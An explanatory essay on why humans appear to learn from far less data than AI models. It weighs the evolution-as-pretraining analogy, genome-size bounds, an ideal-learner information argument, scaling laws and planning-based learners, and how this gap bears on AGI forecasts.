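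Much of that information is probably of little use, since one glance at a room is nearly the same as the next. Byrnes, who commented on the post, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, yet people blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else. Patel makes the same argument and adds deaf people who sign, but they are a weaker example. A deaf child with signing parents gets plenty of language, and deaf children who get very little language early on often have lasting difficulties. The evidence from blind people shows that a large amount of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, but it barely changes the gap in language that Patel describes.

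### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, defended the comparison with evolution in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. It can't have learned to do this, so he inferred that evolution has some way of encoding the strengths of neural connections in DNA, though he didn't know how. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it also produces a starting point with a lot built in. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train a model to imitate text from the internet.

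Patel objected that DNA has no room for the strength of every synapse, and suggested that evolution had instead found the algorithm that learns during a lifetime. Karpathy largely agreed, saying that the genome obviously doesn't store the connection strengths and that "some miraculous compression" must be going on. He then distinguished the facts a model picks up in pretraining from the internal circuits it develops for tasks such as spotting a pattern in its prompt and continuing it. He thinks the facts may hold models back, and he would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core" that can solve problems.

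Evolution can't have taught anyone history or chemistry, so if it resembles pretraining at all, it must do so by producing the ability to learn. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered Patel a looser version of the comparison in *We are near the end of the exponential*. He places pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, because a model starts with random parameters while a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He places a model's learning from its prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

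### What fits into the genome

Patel repeats his objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which gives the genome's size as three gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins. But the genome takes up only 775 megabytes at two bits per letter, and Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700. The protein-coding share is also the wrong share to use, because most functional DNA is regulatory. The table compares several sizes for the genome with a five-trillion-parameter model, Patel's guess for a leading model, at one byte per parameter.

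| What might store the parameters | Size | How many times larger the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, Patel's figure | 3 GB | 1,700 |
| Genome at two bits per letter | 775 MB | 6,500 |
| Functional tenth of the genome | 78 MB | 64,000 |
| Estimated design of the brain | 2–16 MB | 310,000–2.5 million |

Patel's argument was already strong enough with the three-gigabyte figure, and the correct figure, about a quarter of that, strengthens it. Even if the functional genome stored nothing but one-byte parameters, it could hold only 78 million, fewer than the 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Wellesley College adds that any inherited language model would have to work equally well for every language, because a child's genes don't depend on which language the parents speak.

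The bound therefore excludes an inherited copy of a large trained network. It doesn't exclude an inherited layout, learning rules, or innate rewards, all of which can be specified briefly. Patel suggests that evolution found the brain's hyperparameters, which in AI are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers. He also includes loss functions. Marblestone's proposed curriculum of many loss functions would fit within the bound too, as would some small ready-made circuits. A zebra foal's ability to run is a good example of such circuits, but much of the rhythm of walking comes from the spinal cord, so the foal's running is little evidence that the cortex inherits detailed connections.

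Researchers disagree about how much of people's fast learning such an inheritance can explain. Zador thinks it explains most of it. He wrote on one slide that "animal learning is no better than machine learning" and that animals' advantage comes from innate structure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, accepted part of this in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks evolution may well explain vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But he argued that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period".

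A new skill can still draw on old expectations. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. The rules stayed the same, but the time people needed to finish rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Much of people's speed at the original game, which they had never played, came from what they already expected of objects. The players were adults, so the experiment can't separate what they had inherited from what they had learned, but it weakens the argument that people who learn a new skill quickly do so because they have a better learning algorithm.

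Patel has another objection to the analogy that doesn't depend on the genome. If pretraining brings a model level with a newborn, or even with an educated adult, it should need little further training to learn a new skill. Yet AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, and a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a practice problem that a student would try once or twice. When Patel raised this, Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said its goal isn't to teach a model every possible skill. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text did badly on other kinds, and began to generalise only when the text became broad. He expects models to generalise from practice tasks in the same way once the tasks are broad enough.

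Models also learn quickly from their prompts. They can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Patel compared how much data a model stores per token from its training and from its prompt. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.07 bits of storage in its parameters for each token. While it works on a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary data per token, 35 million times as much. Storage isn't the same as learning, but the difference might help explain why a model adapts so well to its prompt and so slowly in training.

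### The most an ideal learner could lose

The genome can't hold a trained network, but it might still greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. For an ideal learner, this reduction has an exact limit.

Suppose two learners predict the same stream of text, sounds and images, one piece at a time. For each piece, a learner loses −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to what came next. A learner that gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance loses three bits. One learner starts with a person's innate prior, treated here as a method of prediction, *q*. The other starts with no information about the world. It uses every possible program for making predictions and gives a program of *ℓ* bits a starting weight of 2^−*ℓ*. This weighting is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s.

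The probability that the ideal learner gives to a whole stream *x* is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all these programs give it. One of the programs is the shortest program for *q*, which has *K*(*q*) bits, so the sum can't be smaller than that program's own contribution:

*M*(*x*) ≥ 2^(−*K*(*q*)) × *q*(*x*)

Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about losses:

loss of the ideal learner ≤ loss of *q* + *K*(*q*)

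The innate prior comes from the genome working in a cell, so *K*(*q*) is at most the length of the functional genome plus a constant *c*. The constant covers a description of the egg and a program that simulates the cell's chemistry. The functional genome has 310 million letters, or 6.2 × 10^8 bits. Leaving *c* aside, the ideal learner can never fall more than that many bits behind, so its average disadvantage must shrink as the stream gets longer.

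| Tokens seen | Largest average disadvantage per token, functional genome | The same for a brain design of 2–16 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million (a childhood) | 3.1 bits | 0.08–0.64 bits |
| 10 billion | 0.06 bits | 0.002–0.013 bits |
| 30 trillion | 0.00002 bits | less than 0.000005 bits |

A token of English text carries about four bits, so the limit allows inheritance to make a very large difference during childhood. After ten billion tokens, inheritance could hardly matter. Real models train on thousands of times more, and an ideal learner would have made up for the missing genome long before the end of that training. If evolution explains why models need trillions of tokens, the reason can't simply be that they lack the information in human DNA.

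The limit applies only to prediction. An animal also has to act, and one that first learns about cliffs by falling off them may die, even though the mistake might add very few bits to its prediction error.

### Why a real learner can lose much more

No computer can run the ideal learner, because there are about 2^(6.2 × 10^8) possible programs the length of the functional genome, and some of them run forever. Much smaller versions of the problem are also hard. In his interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone noted that calculating the exact probability of each possible cause of an observation tends to be intractable, so practical methods test a sample of causes, which takes time. A trained neural network avoids this by going straight from the observation to a likely answer, but it has to be trained first.

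When computation is limited, a small amount of inherited information can be worth any amount of data. Suppose an encryption program with a secret 256-bit key produces a stream of 0s and 1s. The ideal learner loses at most 256 bits plus the length of the program, and then predicts almost perfectly. A realistic learner never finds the key, so it can only guess, and it loses one bit per digit. After a trillion digits, it is a trillion bits behind a learner that started with the key.

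The brain's design is much easier to find than a cryptographic key, but evolution still had to do an enormous search, which Cotra's evolution anchor puts at 10^41 FLOP. A few megabytes of learning rules and rewards could hold the results of that search and spare a child far more experience than their size suggests. Patel is right that DNA doesn't store pretrained parameters, but that doesn't limit how much of the data gap evolution can explain.

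An experiment with language models shows the effect on a small scale. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a model on artificial patterns before giving it any text. Each pattern was a grid of cells that changed from step to step under a randomly chosen rule, and the model had to work out the rule to predict the next step. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model without the preparation. Preparing the model with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. A short program can generate such patterns, so an ideal learner would gain almost nothing from them, but the real model benefited. A genome could similarly generate patterns for the brain to learn from. Bursts of activity in the developing eye, for example, give the visual system patterned signals before birth.

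### Experience, size and planning

The 2026 post that counted bits of vision also argues that evolution alone is a poor explanation, because it leaves open what evolution supplied. The post attributes the gap to several causes, mainly experience, size and planning.

Many comparisons between how children and neural networks learn are unfair because the child has prior experience. A child who hears "zebra" for the first time already knows about animals, horses and stripes, and only has to connect the word to them. A network that starts with random parameters has to learn all of that from the same examples that teach it the word. The post's author thinks that much of deep learning's apparent inefficiency comes from training each network from scratch.

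Larger networks need less data to reach a given accuracy. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos has ten trillion parameters, according to one rumour. The gap is largest for cars. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, or one for every 4,700 synapses in the brain. Equating a synapse with a parameter is only a guess, but it would have to be far off to close a gap that large.

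Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that size can't explain enough. He relies on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022. A model's prediction error after training is about

*E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. For a model that divides its compute in the best way between parameters and data, *αA*/*N*^*α* equals *βB*/*D*^*β*. If the number of parameters then becomes infinite, the middle term vanishes, and the model can reach the same error with less data. The saving is a factor of

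(1 + *β*/*α*)^(1/*β*)

With the original values of 0.34 for *α* and 0.28 for *β*, the factor is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. Many companies train smaller models on more data than the formula recommends, to make them cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the recommended data, the factor rises to about 29. That is still far smaller than a gap of 50,000 or more, so Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve".

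The formula shows that adding parameters to current models won't close the gap if training otherwise stays the same. It is less informative about brains, because it measures next-token prediction, at which people are worse than even the language models of 2022. A small change in prediction error might also accompany a large change in what a model can do. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes that brains are huge networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and carefully filtered sets of data. Such a network would memorise little and perform badly until late in training, but then generalise well. If he is right, size helps a great deal, but only with a different way of training.

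A learner that plans builds a model of how its world works and practises inside it. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that does this, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. It beat the human benchmark on 15 of them and averaged 2.4 times the human score. On *Private Eye*, which has rare rewards and takes a lot of exploring, it scored 100, while people score about 70,000. Language models mostly don't practise inside a model of the world, because their training uses real attempts at tasks that a computer can check.

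Nearly all of these remedies use more computation to learn more from each example. Larger networks take more computation to run, and a program that simulates thousands of games has to calculate every one. The post therefore predicts that human-like learning will need more compute than today's leading models use.

### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes thinks the brain really does learn from less data. He agrees that comparing a teenager's hours of driving practice with Waymo's is unfair, and proposes a fairer test in which a known learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

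The post gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn from about two years of varied real driving to drive as well as a person. Such a model would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. The post also says that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning a model of the world that transfers to new situations. Byrnes's test is good because it holds the data fixed. But nobody has tried it with a network the size of a brain, so we can't tell whether the lack of success so far is due to a missing idea or too little computing power.

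Byrnes also objected to leaving imagined practice out of the count. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, played about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People can also replay events in their heads, but they mostly stop attending to the world while they do it, so this takes up some of their limited time. A commenter suggested that the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible.

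He concedes that the explanation from size is consistent. A brain could be like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain both why it learns from less data and why nobody has built its equal. He rejects this explanation because brains differ from language models in other ways. For example, brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

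Another exchange was about a 2021 program that learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people do. Its designers had built in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. Byrnes replied that the program didn't use deep learning, so it couldn't show that deep learning is efficient. Another reader answered that it still shows how much of human speed could come from prior expectations, whatever the algorithm. Both are right, and the point about expectations fits the experiment with the redrawn video game. The program also suggests that a fairly small set of concepts, if evolution could supply them, might save a learner a lot of experience.

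### Forecasts from the same gap

People have drawn very different forecasts from this gap. Byrnes expects a much better algorithm that needs little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level AI at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He later guessed that a single gaming graphics card could even train one from scratch. He says his main reason is an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and that sample efficiency plays only a small part. Closing the data gap therefore wouldn't by itself refute him.

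*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency among six problems that researchers must solve before AI can match people, including continual learning and reliability. According to Bouchard, language models have made no progress on any of them, and the time until AGI is the time it takes to solve all six. The claim of no progress is hard to reconcile with models that learn a new tool from its manual or finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Even if all six problems remain open, we can't infer from that when AGI will arrive, and Bouchard agrees that the timing is hard to predict.

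According to the 2026 post, the gap suggests that human-like learning will take more compute, and training such an AI would need at least a thousand times what the best gaming card can supply. One commenter expects data centres to be able to handle models with a quadrillion parameters in three to five years. That commenter thinks scaling to that size would probably produce AGI even without a breakthrough in learning, but that this AGI would be slow to acquire deep skills and so wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence.

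The comparison with evolution doesn't determine when advanced AI will arrive either, since Karpathy and Amodei both accept some version of it but give different forecasts. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that useful AI employees were about a decade away, an estimate he based mostly on intuition after 15 years in the field. A few months later, Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected AI to handle programming from start to finish in one or two years. He called the difference in sample efficiency between humans and models a real puzzle that "probably doesn't matter".

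Patel takes the puzzle more seriously, but he agrees that AI can be extremely valuable without solving it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who must read every public program on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because life is too short and they could work on only one project at a time. A company, however, can train a model this way once and use it in billions of sessions, which keeps the cost per session low. This approach works best for common tasks that appear in the training data. Many jobs also involve unfamiliar problems, and Patel would bet that employers will want more human software engineers in 2028 than when he wrote in 2026.

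He says AI companies plan to handle the unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. He leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can do that. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that weak sample efficiency would slow this process without stopping it, because it would slow every stage by about the same proportion. For example, if a shortage of data made every stage 50% longer, three successive improvements that would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5 months would take 18, 12 and 7.5 months, and progress would still accelerate.
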